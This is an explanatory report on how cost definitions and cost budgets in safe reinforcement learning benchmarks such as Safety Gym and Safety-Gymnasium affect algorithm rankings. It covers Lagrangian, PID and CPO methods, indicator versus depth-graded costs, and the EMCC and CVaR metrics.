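# How hand-designed costs and cost budgets shape the results of safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

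## Background: how safe reinforcement learning is scored

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to do a task well while keeping some kind of harm within limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent, such as a program that steers a small robot, reads its sensors, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It repeats this, often a thousand times or more, until the episode ends. The total reward from one episode is the return. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The agent tries many kinds of actions, including dangerous ones, and training makes the dangerous ones more likely too if high returns follow them.

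In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI argued that subtracting a penalty from the reward for unsafe behaviour is a poor way to specify safety. A designer cannot tell from the size of the penalty how safe the trained agent will be. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also does not guarantee safe behaviour during training. They proposed using a reward function for the task, a separate cost function that measures how unsafe each time step is, and a limit on the total cost.

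### The constrained problem

The formal version of that proposal is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In the form that Safety Gym uses for scoring, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode it produces, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The cost budget $d$ is also called the cost limit or threshold. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many episodes, which differ because the environment and the policy's choices are partly random. A policy is feasible if its average total cost is at most $d$, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. Lowering the cost further below $d$ brings no benefit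 in this formulation. The general CMDP allows several cost functions, each with its own budget, but Ray and his co-authors combined all safety requirements into one cost function.

Theoretical papers usually discount the same sums, multiplying the term at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of a collision at the start, whereas the benchmark's plain sum counts them equally. There is therefore a small mismatch between the sum an algorithm is derived for and the sum it is scored on, regardless of which hazards the benchmark's designers choose.

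*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) plots return against cost and examines the Pareto frontier, the upper edge where no other policy has both a higher return and a lower cost. Choosing a budget $d$ means choosing a point on that curve. Tightening the budget slightly reduces return a lot where the curve is steep and very little where it is flat.

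Ray and colleagues justify singling out one point, rather than reporting the whole curve, by arguing that safety requirements usually saturate. Past some level, reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the budget marks that level. This describes real engineering requirements reasonably well, such as when somebody has worked out how much wear a joint can take. It is harder to apply to a simulated robot crossing imaginary danger zones, because no outside fact fixes the saturation point.

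### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's Safety Gym supplied the first widely used set of tasks in this form. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and offers three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which the agent must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve joints, so the agent must learn to walk before it can learn to move safely.

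The robots share an arena with five kinds of object that can incur cost. Hazards are circles painted on the ground that the robot can cross without resistance. Vases are small, light blocks that the robot should not touch or move. Pillars are rigid obstacles. Gremlins are moving objects that the robot must avoid. Buttons are targets in one of the tasks, and pressing the wrong one incurs cost. The robot senses these objects through a coarse imitation of lidar, with a separate reading for each kind.

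Safety Gym combines each robot with three tasks (Goal, Button and Push) and three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and exists for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many more, and together these two levels provide 18 constrained environments. The simulator draws a new random layout for every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot drives through a hazard. When the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere and the episode continues.

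Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023) built it at Peking University after the software link between Safety Gym and MuJoCo stopped receiving updates. They added two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant, several tasks, and a library of 16 algorithms called SafePO. They also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them shaking, so tasks with the same name differ slightly between the two suites. According to its documentation, the Goal task keeps the cut-off at 1,000 steps.

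| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Approaching and reaching a marked circle | Entering hazards; at level 2, also disturbing vases |
| Button | Approaching and pressing the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons |
| Push | Getting a box into a marked circle | Hazards; at level 2, also touching pillars |
| Circle | Moving fast along a circular track | Going beyond a boundary that cuts across the track |
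| Velocity | Moving forward fast | Exceeding a speed limit |

Circle and the velocity tasks differ in kind from the other three. Circle comes from an earlier paper and was only a debugging task in Safety Gym. For a robot at position $(x, y)$ with velocity $v$, its reward and cost are

$$R=\frac{v^{\top}[-y,\,x]}{1+\big|\,\lVert (x,y)\rVert-\rho\,\big|},\qquad C=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|x|>x_{\lim}\big]$$

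where $\rho$ is the radius of the track. The reward is highest for going round fast and close to the track, and the cost applies whenever the robot is too far to the left or right. The best safe path therefore follows the boundary on both sides. In the velocity tasks the agent controls a standard simulated body such as HalfCheetah or Humanoid. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page sets the cost at 1 for every step above the speed threshold. There are no obstacles and no layout. Speed earns the reward and speed incurs the cost, so the conflict between the two is as direct as it could be.

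### How algorithms use the cost

In the simplest approach, a fixed penalty, the designer picks a number $\lambda$ and trains an ordinary agent on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. In theory, some value $\lambda^*$ makes this equivalent to the constrained problem. Finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem, as Spoor and colleagues note, because the designer can't tell from $\lambda$ what the resulting policy's cost will be. Training doesn't use the budget $d$, so the designer can only check afterwards whether the agent met it.

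**Lagrangian methods.** These adjust $\lambda$, now called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. They look for the solution of

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

In practice the algorithm goes round a loop. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their total cost. It then updates the multiplier, improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and starts again. The gradient update of the multiplier is

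$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big(\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)_+$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose $d$ is 50 and $\eta$ is 0.01. A batch that averages a cost of 90 raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, a following batch at 70 raises it by another 0.2, and $\lambda$ begins to fall only when the average drops below 50. The policy improvement in the middle of the loop can come from any standard method. The usual ones are TRPO and PPO, two algorithms that limit how far a single update can move the policy, and the combinations go by the names TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

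The main weakness of the Lagrangian method is that the cost can oscillate around the budget. The multiplier grows for as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back into line. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost climbs again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this pattern in terms of control engineering. The gradient update is an integral controller, which acts only on the accumulated error, and integral controllers oscillate when badly tuned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns for the same reason that a policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

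**PID updates.** The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed is the full controller that engineers use for thermostats and motors, with proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+,\qquad \partial_k=\big(J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)_+$$

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big(K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big)_+$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess over budget and disappears when the excess does. The integral term is the old update, which is still needed to remove any lasting violation. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even when cost is still under budget, and is zero when cost falls. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method. The drawback is having three gains to tune instead of one learning rate.

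Both updates are sensitive to the units of reward and cost. Stooke and his co-authors observe that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a multiplier ten times as large. The same reasoning applies to cost. If a designer doubles every cost and the budget, the problem is mathematically the same, but under the plain gradient update the effective penalty changes four times as fast, because the measured excess doubles and each unit of $\lambda$ weighs twice as much. A change of scale that doesn't affect safety can therefore change how a Lagrangian method learns, unless someone retunes it.

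**Constrained Policy Optimization.** CPO drops the slowly adapting multiplier. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it, the algorithm solves a small constrained problem at every update. Writing $x$ for the proposed change in the network's parameters, the problem is

$$\max_{x}\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

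The vectors $g$ and $b$ estimate how return and cost respond to each parameter, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current distance from the budget. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour, and $\delta$ caps that amount. The changes within the cap form the trust region, where the linear estimates are still roughly right. CPO computes the multipliers for this problem from scratch at each update. If no change inside the trust region would meet the budget, it takes a step that only reduces cost, regardless of reward. Finally, it checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shrinks the step if the constraint fails.

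The attraction of CPO is a guarantee that covers every update during training. The guarantee is looser than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues prove that the idealised update keeps the discounted cost below

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in any state, of the new policy's actions over the old policy's. With the settings in SafePO ($\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$) the extra term comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. A policy that incurs one unit of cost at every single step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound stops excluding anything once $\epsilon$ passes 0.07. How well CPO keeps to a budget is a question for experiments.

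The original CPO experiments mostly constrained the raw cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This estimate gave the algorithm early warning and smoothed out a sparse signal. Ray and his co-authors left it out when they ran CPO on Safety Gym, so the two papers tested CPO under different cost signals as well as on different tasks.

Many later algorithms are variations on these ideas. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces one such algorithm, groups competing methods into primal-dual methods (including the Lagrangian updates above), augmented Lagrangian methods, penalty methods and second-order trust-region methods (including CPO).

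### The designer's choices, and what an artifact is

Before any of these algorithms can run, someone has to decide what counts as a cost, how much cost to allow, and where to place the hazards.

The designer's first decision, which events incur a cost, is more arbitrary than a list of dangerous objects suggests. In level 1 of the Goal task, the robot can hit the arena's one vase without incurring a cost, but in level 2 the same collision incurs one. The same is true of the pillar in the Push task. The designer also decides how much each event costs, and both suites by default use an indicator cost, which is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

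Safety Gym supplies costs but no cost budget, leaving that choice to the human designer of the system. The experiments in its paper set the budget $d$ to 25 in every environment, and SafePO kept that value. Spoor et al. remark that people often set the budget arbitrarily, without asking how restrictive it is for the task.

Layout is the least visible of the three decisions because the simulator randomises it. But the designer still sets the number and size of the hazards and the area where they can appear. These choices determine how often the direct route to a goal is unsafe.

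In this report, an artifact is a result that reflects how the benchmark was set up and would change under an equally reasonable setup. The main evidence of an artifact is a change in the ranking of algorithms when a defensible setting changes. For example, if algorithm A beats algorithm B at one sensible budget but loses to it at another, the claim that A is better depends partly on the budget. A drop in every algorithm's return under a tighter budget is not an artifact, because the benchmark is meant to measure that trade-off.

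A setting can fairly be called defensible if a careful designer could have chosen it before seeing any results. Without this restriction, an absurd setting could overturn any ranking. For example, a budget of 1,000 is not defensible, because each step incurs at most one unit of cost and no policy could exceed the budget.

Rescoring trained agents under a new cost budget doesn't show how their algorithms would compare if trained for that budget. Suppose agent A finishes training with a return of 20 and a cost of 48, and agent B with a return of 23 and a cost of 54. A wins if the budget is 50, and B wins if it is 60. But A was trained for a budget of 50, and might have earned a higher return if it had been trained for 60. Rescoring therefore shows only that the ranking of these two agents depends on the budget. Comparing the algorithms at the new budget requires retraining them, with enough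 runs to tell a real reversal from luck. Ray et al. trained each algorithm three times per environment, which is few when two algorithms have similar results.

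## What a one-or-zero cost records and what it discards

The simulator first calculates a raw number for each kind of object, which for some objects reflects how bad the event was. To get the default indicator cost, it then replaces any number above zero with a 1.

### How the simulator computes the cost

At each time step the simulator goes through the kinds of object that carry a cost in the task. In level 2 of Goal these are hazards and vases, ten of each according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page. For a hazard, the simulator measures the distance $h$ from the robot to the hazard's centre. If $h$ is no larger than the hazard's radius $R$, the robot is inside, and the raw cost is

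$$c_{\text{raw}}=k\,(R-h)$$

where $k$ is a weight, normally 1. This formula comes from Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom*, the documentation page on fixed objects. The raw cost is simply the robot's depth inside the hazard, zero at the edge and $R$ at the centre. The other objects follow different rules:

| Unsafe event | Raw cost per step | What makes the raw cost larger |
|---|---|---|
| Being inside a hazard | Depth in metres | Going deeper |
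| Touching a vase | 1 | Nothing |
| Setting a vase in motion | The vase's speed in metres per second | Hitting it harder |
| Touching a pillar | 1 | Nothing |
| Touching a gremlin | 1 | Nothing |
| Pressing a wrong button | 1 | Nothing |

The weights in the table are the defaults in *engine.py*, the Safety Gym file that builds each environment. Designers can also add a cost for how far a vase has moved from its starting place, but the weight of that cost is zero by default. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page, on movable objects, confirms that level 2 of Goal uses only the contact and speed costs.

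Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym then combines the raw costs. It returns a separate cost for each kind of object and an aggregate, which is either the sum of all costs or a flag for whether any of them was above zero. The `constrain_indicator` setting, which is on by default, selects the flag. According to a comment in Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to the company's own training library, the setting changes every positive cost to 1 and makes the total 1 if any component is positive.

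A robot in level 2 of Goal might be 0.05 metres from the centre of a hazard of radius 0.2 metres while pushing a vase at 0.3 metres per second. Its raw costs would total 1.45, made up of 0.15 for depth, 1 for contact and 0.3 for the vase's speed. Another robot that is one millimetre inside the edge of a hazard would have a raw cost of 0.001. Both steps cost 1 after the raw totals are converted to one or zero.

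### What the cut removes

A one-or-zero cost discards depth, speed and the number of things going wrong at once. The simulator sets the signal for each kind of object to 0 or 1 separately, so these signals still show which kinds the robot disturbed. But Ray and his co-authors trained and scored their agents only on the aggregate cost, which is the same for a step with a hazard and a vase as for a step with either one.

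Force is different because the raw cost never included it. A robot that brushes a pillar and a robot that rams one both have a raw cost of 1, so turning the indicator off would not distinguish them. A cost for hard collisions would require a new measurement.

The same loss occurs in tasks without obstacles. Ji and colleagues describe the velocity cost in terms of the agent's speed in the plane, but the scored cost is 1 whether the agent is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit. Their Safety Finger task, in which one robotic hand throws a ball to another, restricts three joints of the forefinger:

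$$c_t=\mathbf{1}\big[\,a_2\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ a_3\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ a_4\notin[-10^\circ,10^\circ]\,\big]$$

Here $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ are the joint angles. The cost is 1 whether one joint is a degree out of range or all three are bent as far as they will go.

Reducing the cost to one or zero also makes small technical thresholds far more important. Safety Gym ignores vase speeds below 0.0001 metres per second because, according to a comment in the code, such thresholds reduce noise. Under a graded cost, the threshold hardly matters, since a vase moving at that speed would add only 0.0001 to the total. Under a one-or-zero cost, the threshold determines whether a moving vase makes a step unsafe, and the same vase adds a full unit at every step, as much as one flying across the arena.

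### Grazing and crossing

The example below calculates the difference for a hazard with a radius of 0.2 metres. This is the radius in the code that OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses to run Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Safety Gym's general default is 0.3 metres, which individual tasks can override.

Suppose one policy clips the edges of hazards on 25 separate steps in an episode, each time at a depth of 0.01. Another takes 25 steps to drive straight through the centre of one hazard. If it moves at constant speed, its depth rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 and falls back to 0, so its average depth is 0.1.

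| | Grazing policy | Crossing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 25 | 25 |
| Average depth | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Indicator cost | 25 | 25 |
| Depth-graded cost | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps | 1 | 25 |

Both policies land exactly on the usual budget of 25. The depth-graded cost differs by a factor of ten.

This example somewhat understates how well the indicator separates deep intrusions from shallow ones, because in practice deeper intrusions tend to last longer. The crossing robot covers 0.4 metres in 25 steps, or 0.016 metres per step. At that speed, a robot that cuts straight through the edge of the same hazard, reaching a depth of 0.01 metres, travels about 0.125 metres inside it and needs about 8 steps. The indicator therefore assigns the two passes costs of 25 and 8, a ratio of about three to one. The depth-graded costs are about 2.5 and 0.05, a ratio of roughly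 fifty to one.

If the crossing robot goes twice as fast through the same hazard, it spends half as many steps inside, and both its indicator cost and its depth-graded cost fall by half. The lower costs would reflect a safer crossing if the hazard stood for a hot surface, but not if it stood for a pavement with people on it.

A graded cost would still discard the information in the last row of the table, which is how the unsafe steps are spread over an episode. An episode's cost is a sum over steps, so their order doesn't affect it. Under any per-step cost, 25 unsafe steps scattered through an episode give the same total as 25 in a row, as long as the steps are equally bad.

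### Counting unbroken runs

Ray and his co-authors used summed costs to score both training and the finished policy. They scored training by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode had a total cost of 25. They justified this measure by arguing that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk", but acknowledged that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

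In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones and teaches the agent less about where the safe boundary lies. They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which can be calculated from the sequence of one-or-zero costs alone.

The calculation starts with a rollout, the batch of episodes that an algorithm collects between updates. For each episode $\tau$ in a rollout $D$, one finds the longest unbroken run of costly steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. The largest of these fractions is the rollout's score, and EMCC is the average score over many rollouts:

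$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{MCC}_D\big]$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, the grazing policy above has a fraction of 0.001 and the crossing policy 0.025. Eckel and his co-authors reported EMCC separately for the first, middle and last third of training, and averaged only the worst tenth of the rollouts in each.

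The study compared five algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are on-policy, meaning they learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced. The other three build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps old experience and learns from it repeatedly. SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier, and SAC-LB uses a smoothed barrier function instead. WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst episodes rather than the average over all episodes.

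The tests covered three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, and Circle2D, a small new task with a budget of 5. In Circle2D the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a circular cost region, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Each result is an average over three training runs. On PointCircle1, the Circle task with the Point robot, the order of the algorithms changes a great deal:

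| Algorithm | Cost rate in training | EMCC, last third | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.29 | 35.5 | 13.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.58 | 19.8 | 74.7 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 92.7 |
| SAC-LB | 0.24 | 0.48 | 44.5 | 119.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.21 | 57.5 | 182.4 |

SAC-Lag has the worst cost rate of the five and the best EMCC. Eckel and colleagues compare it with TRPO-Lagrangian to argue that the cost rate misses something important. But SAC-Lag also finished with a cost of 182 against a budget of 25, and it had the highest return. Its EMCC may be low because of the shape of the task. A robot that laps the circle at full speed and ignores the boundary crosses it on one side, comes back, and crosses it on the other, so it breaks the rule constantly but only briefly each time.

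On PointGoal1, the Goal task at level 1, CPO has the lowest cost rate of the five at 0.01, compared with 0.06 for both SAC-Lag and SAC-LB. But the two SAC variants do better by EMCC in every third of training, with values of 0.07 to 0.12 against about 0.2 for CPO. They also earned returns of about 26, while CPO's return was slightly below zero. An agent driving to goals passes through hazards quickly, while one that hasn't learned to reach them can sit in a hazard for a long time. EMCC may therefore reflect competence at the task as much as caution in this comparison.

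The way EMCC takes its maximum also biases both of these comparisons against the on-policy algorithm. An on-policy rollout held 20 episodes on PointCircle1 and 10 on PointGoal1, whereas an off-policy rollout held one. Suppose two algorithms behave identically, and one episode in twenty contains a very long unsafe run. Such a run appears in 5 per cent of single-episode rollouts and 64 per cent of 20-episode rollouts. Among the worst tenth of rollouts, it appears in half of the single-episode ones and all of the 20-episode ones. The on-policy algorithm therefore gets a worse EMCC for the same behaviour, and it was the one that dropped in the ranking on both tasks. The reversals would be more convincing with equal numbers of episodes per rollout.

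One comparison goes against that bias. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC is 0.20 and WCSAC's is 0.50. CPO's EMCC is lower even though each of its rollouts had ten episodes in which a long violation could occur, so this is the best evidence in the paper that EMCC adds information. However, the final policies rank in the opposite order on cost, with CPO at 8.3, over the budget of 5, and WCSAC at 0.01.

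A low EMCC does not prove that a policy is safe, and TRPO-Lagrangian is the clearest example. On the same level, it learned to go straight through the cost region, at a cost of 9 per episode. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 is a fraction of 0.18, and its EMCC was 0.19 in both the second and final thirds of training, the lowest of the five algorithms each time. SAC-LB, which ended training with a cost of zero, had an EMCC of 0.56. Eckel and his co-authors recognise the problem and advise reading EMCC alongside the average cost curve, where a policy stuck above the budget is easy to spot.

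Dividing by episode length raises another difficulty on HopperVelocity, a velocity task with a one-legged body in which episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower total cost per episode than SAC-LB but a higher EMCC, 0.85 against 0.76, because its episodes were much shorter. The paper concludes that SAC-LB explored more safely, which is right if safety is judged by the share of an episode spent in violation. But a hopper that speeds for 17 steps of a 20-step episode scores 0.85, and one that speeds for 760 steps out of 1,000 scores 0.76, so the division can also give the longer violation a lower score. Over the last third of training, the two measures rank the algorithms almost identically on this task. Only SAC-Lag and SAC-LB, both far over budget, switch places at the bottom.

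EMCC also does not measure how far a violation goes past the limit. In Circle, a robot that spends 100 consecutive steps a centimetre outside the boundary has the same longest run of violations as one that spends 100 consecutive steps far beyond it. This matters particularly in Circle because the best safe path follows the boundary, so a robot can stay slightly outside it for many steps.

### Measuring the worst episodes

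Severity can also differ between episodes. A policy that costs 25 in every episode and a policy that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth have the same average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, separates them by averaging only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,C\;\big|\;C\ge q_{1-\alpha}\,\big]$$

where $C$ is an episode's total cost and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level that only a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach or exceed. With $\alpha=0.1$, the steady policy has a CVaR of 25 and the erratic one has a CVaR of 250.

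When Safety Gym appeared, researchers had already used other constraints in place of one on the average cost. Ray and colleagues list constraints on CVaR, constraints on the probability that an episode's cost reaches some level (chance constraints), and constraints that set a separate limit for every state.

Eckel et al. reported CVaR for the finished policies with $\alpha=0.5$, which is the average cost of the worse half of episodes. Even this mild version changes some results. On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian, WCSAC and SAC-LB have average costs of 75, 93 and 120, but their CVaR values are 140, 140 and 138. TRPO-Lagrangian's lower average came from its better episodes, since its worse half were about as costly as the others'. On PointGoal1, CPO has a lower average cost than SAC-Lag (42.6 against 57.1) but a slightly higher CVaR (85.2 against 83.0). With ten test episodes for each of three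 training runs, a CVaR gap of about two points could easily be chance. CPO's CVaR is exactly twice its average, so the better half of its episodes must have had zero cost.

A policy can also meet the budget on average cost but exceed it on CVaR. On the third of Circle2D's four levels, where the budget was 5, CPO's average cost was 4.94 and its CVaR was 6.35.

Training on CVaR did not reliably produce safer policies in these experiments. WCSAC incurred almost no cost on the hardest level of Circle2D, but on PointGoal1 it was neither safe nor useful, finishing with an average cost of 42 and a return of about -5.

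CVaR does not distinguish the grazing policy from the crossing policy. If both have a total cost of 25 in every episode, both have a CVaR of 25, because CVaR is calculated from episode totals, which omit the depth and order of violations. To capture all of these differences, a benchmark would need a graded cost within each step, a measure of consecutive violations within each episode, and a measure of the worst episodes.

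### Why designers use indicators anyway

The argument for indicator costs is mostly that they make the designer's job easier. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends using only indicator costs, each marking whether some event has occurred, because this makes the desired behaviour easier to specify. It also makes the budget easier to interpret, because the average total of an indicator is the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time on average, whether the constraint concerns a hazard, a gremlin or a speed limit. A budget for the depth-graded cost would be in metres of depth added up over steps, and a designer would probably struggle to say how many are acceptable.

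The raw costs in Safety Gym are also a poor substitute as they stand. Touching a pillar incurs a cost of 1 per step, while a hazard of radius 0.2 can never incur more than 0.2, so one step against a pillar counts as much as five steps at the centre of a hazard. That ratio follows from the hazard's radius rather than from how dangerous the two things are, and a designer who enlarged the hazards to 0.3 would change it without meaning to. The budget would also need to change, because a straight crossing incurs a depth cost of 2.5, so a budget of 25 would permit ten crossings per episode where the indicator permits one.

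The indicator still involves an arbitrary choice of weights, because it gives every event the same weight. Pressing a wrong button for one step adds the same cost as hitting a moving gremlin, and a designer who thinks the gremlin is worse cannot express that in a single one-or-zero cost. Separate budgets for gremlins and buttons would solve that, but the designer would have to choose several budgets instead of one.

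Researchers could keep the one-or-zero cost as the constraint and still report more than its total. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, users can change an object's cost formula. The simulator also already computes how far the agent is inside a hazard and how fast a vase is moving. Logging those values during evaluation would not change training, and it would show whether an agent with a cost of 25 had clipped the edges of hazards or driven through the middle of them.

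## How the same algorithms behave under different cost signals

Training on a different cost can change what an algorithm learns, and may help one algorithm but hurt another. To isolate that effect, an experiment has to keep the tasks, algorithms and final scoring method fixed and vary only the cost the agent trains on.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) used a similar design. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym tasks with several different costs, but always counted violations using the original cost. They wanted an agent that never violated the constraints. With a budget of 0.5, both algorithms settled at an average cost of about 0.5 per episode. With a budget of zero, both still committed violations after training converged.

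The paper calls the original cost an indicator, but its appendix gives the hazard cost as the robot's depth inside the hazard, and only the pillar cost is 1 or 0. If the appendix is right, the hazard experiments compare a cost that stays at zero until the robot enters a hazard with costs that start earlier, rather than a one-or-zero cost with a graded one.

One reason for the remaining violations is that both kinds of algorithm rely on a learned estimate of future cost, which tends to be too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian with true values averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found large underestimates in both. An algorithm that looks for the cheapest action tends to pick one whose estimate is too low by chance. If the error $\epsilon_a$ averages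 zero for each action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\,(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\;\le\;\min_{a}\,Q_C(s,a)$$

where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The lower of the two estimates is 0.8 three times out of four, so it averages 0.9.

### Negative budgets

To keep algorithms from overshooting a budget of zero, He et al. tried budgets of −0.1 and −1, which no policy can meet because the cost is never negative. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its return. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

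The update rules explain most of the difference. CPO pursues return only when some change inside its trust region can meet the budget. The largest reduction that its linear estimate allows is $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$, so the condition is

$$J_C(\pi_k)-d\;\le\;\sqrt{2\delta\; b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$$

As violations become rare, there is little cost left to remove, so the cost gradient shrinks and each CPO update can reduce cost by less. With a budget of $d=0$, the excess of cost over the budget shrinks too, and CPO can still pursue reward. With $d=-1$, the excess is always at least 1. Once a single update can't remove that much cost, every update only reduces cost and ignores the reward.

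In PPO-Lagrangian, the budget affects only the multiplier $\lambda$. If the average cost is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.01 per update with a budget of zero and by 0.02 with a budget of −1. But every update still optimizes for reward, and the larger $\lambda$ multiplies a cost signal that is zero in most episodes.

Under a negative budget, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can never fall, so in a long enough run the penalty would far outweigh the reward. He et al. conclude that a negative budget leaves the penalty relatively unchanged, which is a fair description of their runs but not of the method in general.

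### Charging the robot for getting closer

He and colleagues next replaced the cost itself. Writing $\ell_t$ for the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard or obstacle at step $t$, their dense cost is

$$c_t=\max(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t,\;0)$$

When a step brings the robot closer to a hazard, the cost increases by the reduction in distance, and moving away does not lower it. A robot that drives from 2 metres to 0.5 metres from a hazard and then retreats has a cost of 1.5, although it never touched the hazard.

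Under this cost CPO quickly reached zero violations but did badly at the task. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a good return.

The budget was zero, so the robot could meet it only by never getting closer to whichever hazard was nearest. In an arena with several hazards, that rules out most trips to a goal. CPO is designed to meet the budget at each update, which pushes the robot towards staying put.

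PPO-Lagrangian instead weighs the cost against the reward, and in this setup the two are in the same units. The reward for the Goal task is the reduction in distance to the goal, in metres, plus 1 on arrival, so a direct trip of 2 metres earns 3. The distance cost of that trip is at most 2, because a robot that travels 2 metres can get at most 2 metres closer to hazards in total. Even at that maximum cost, the trip is worth making if $\lambda$ is below 1.5, and a smaller $\lambda$ is enough to make a detour round a hazard worthwhile.

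The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising because the agent cannot reach goals and meet the cost budget at the same time. PPO-Lagrangian therefore gets a good return partly because training stopped before the penalty grew too large.

Two variants in the appendix help to show which feature of the dense cost mattered. One drops the maximum, so that moving away earns a refund. The episode total then collapses to

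$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t)=\ell_0-\ell_T$$

which depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. A robot can drive through any number of hazards for free if it ends no closer to one than it began. Both algorithms kept violating under this cost.

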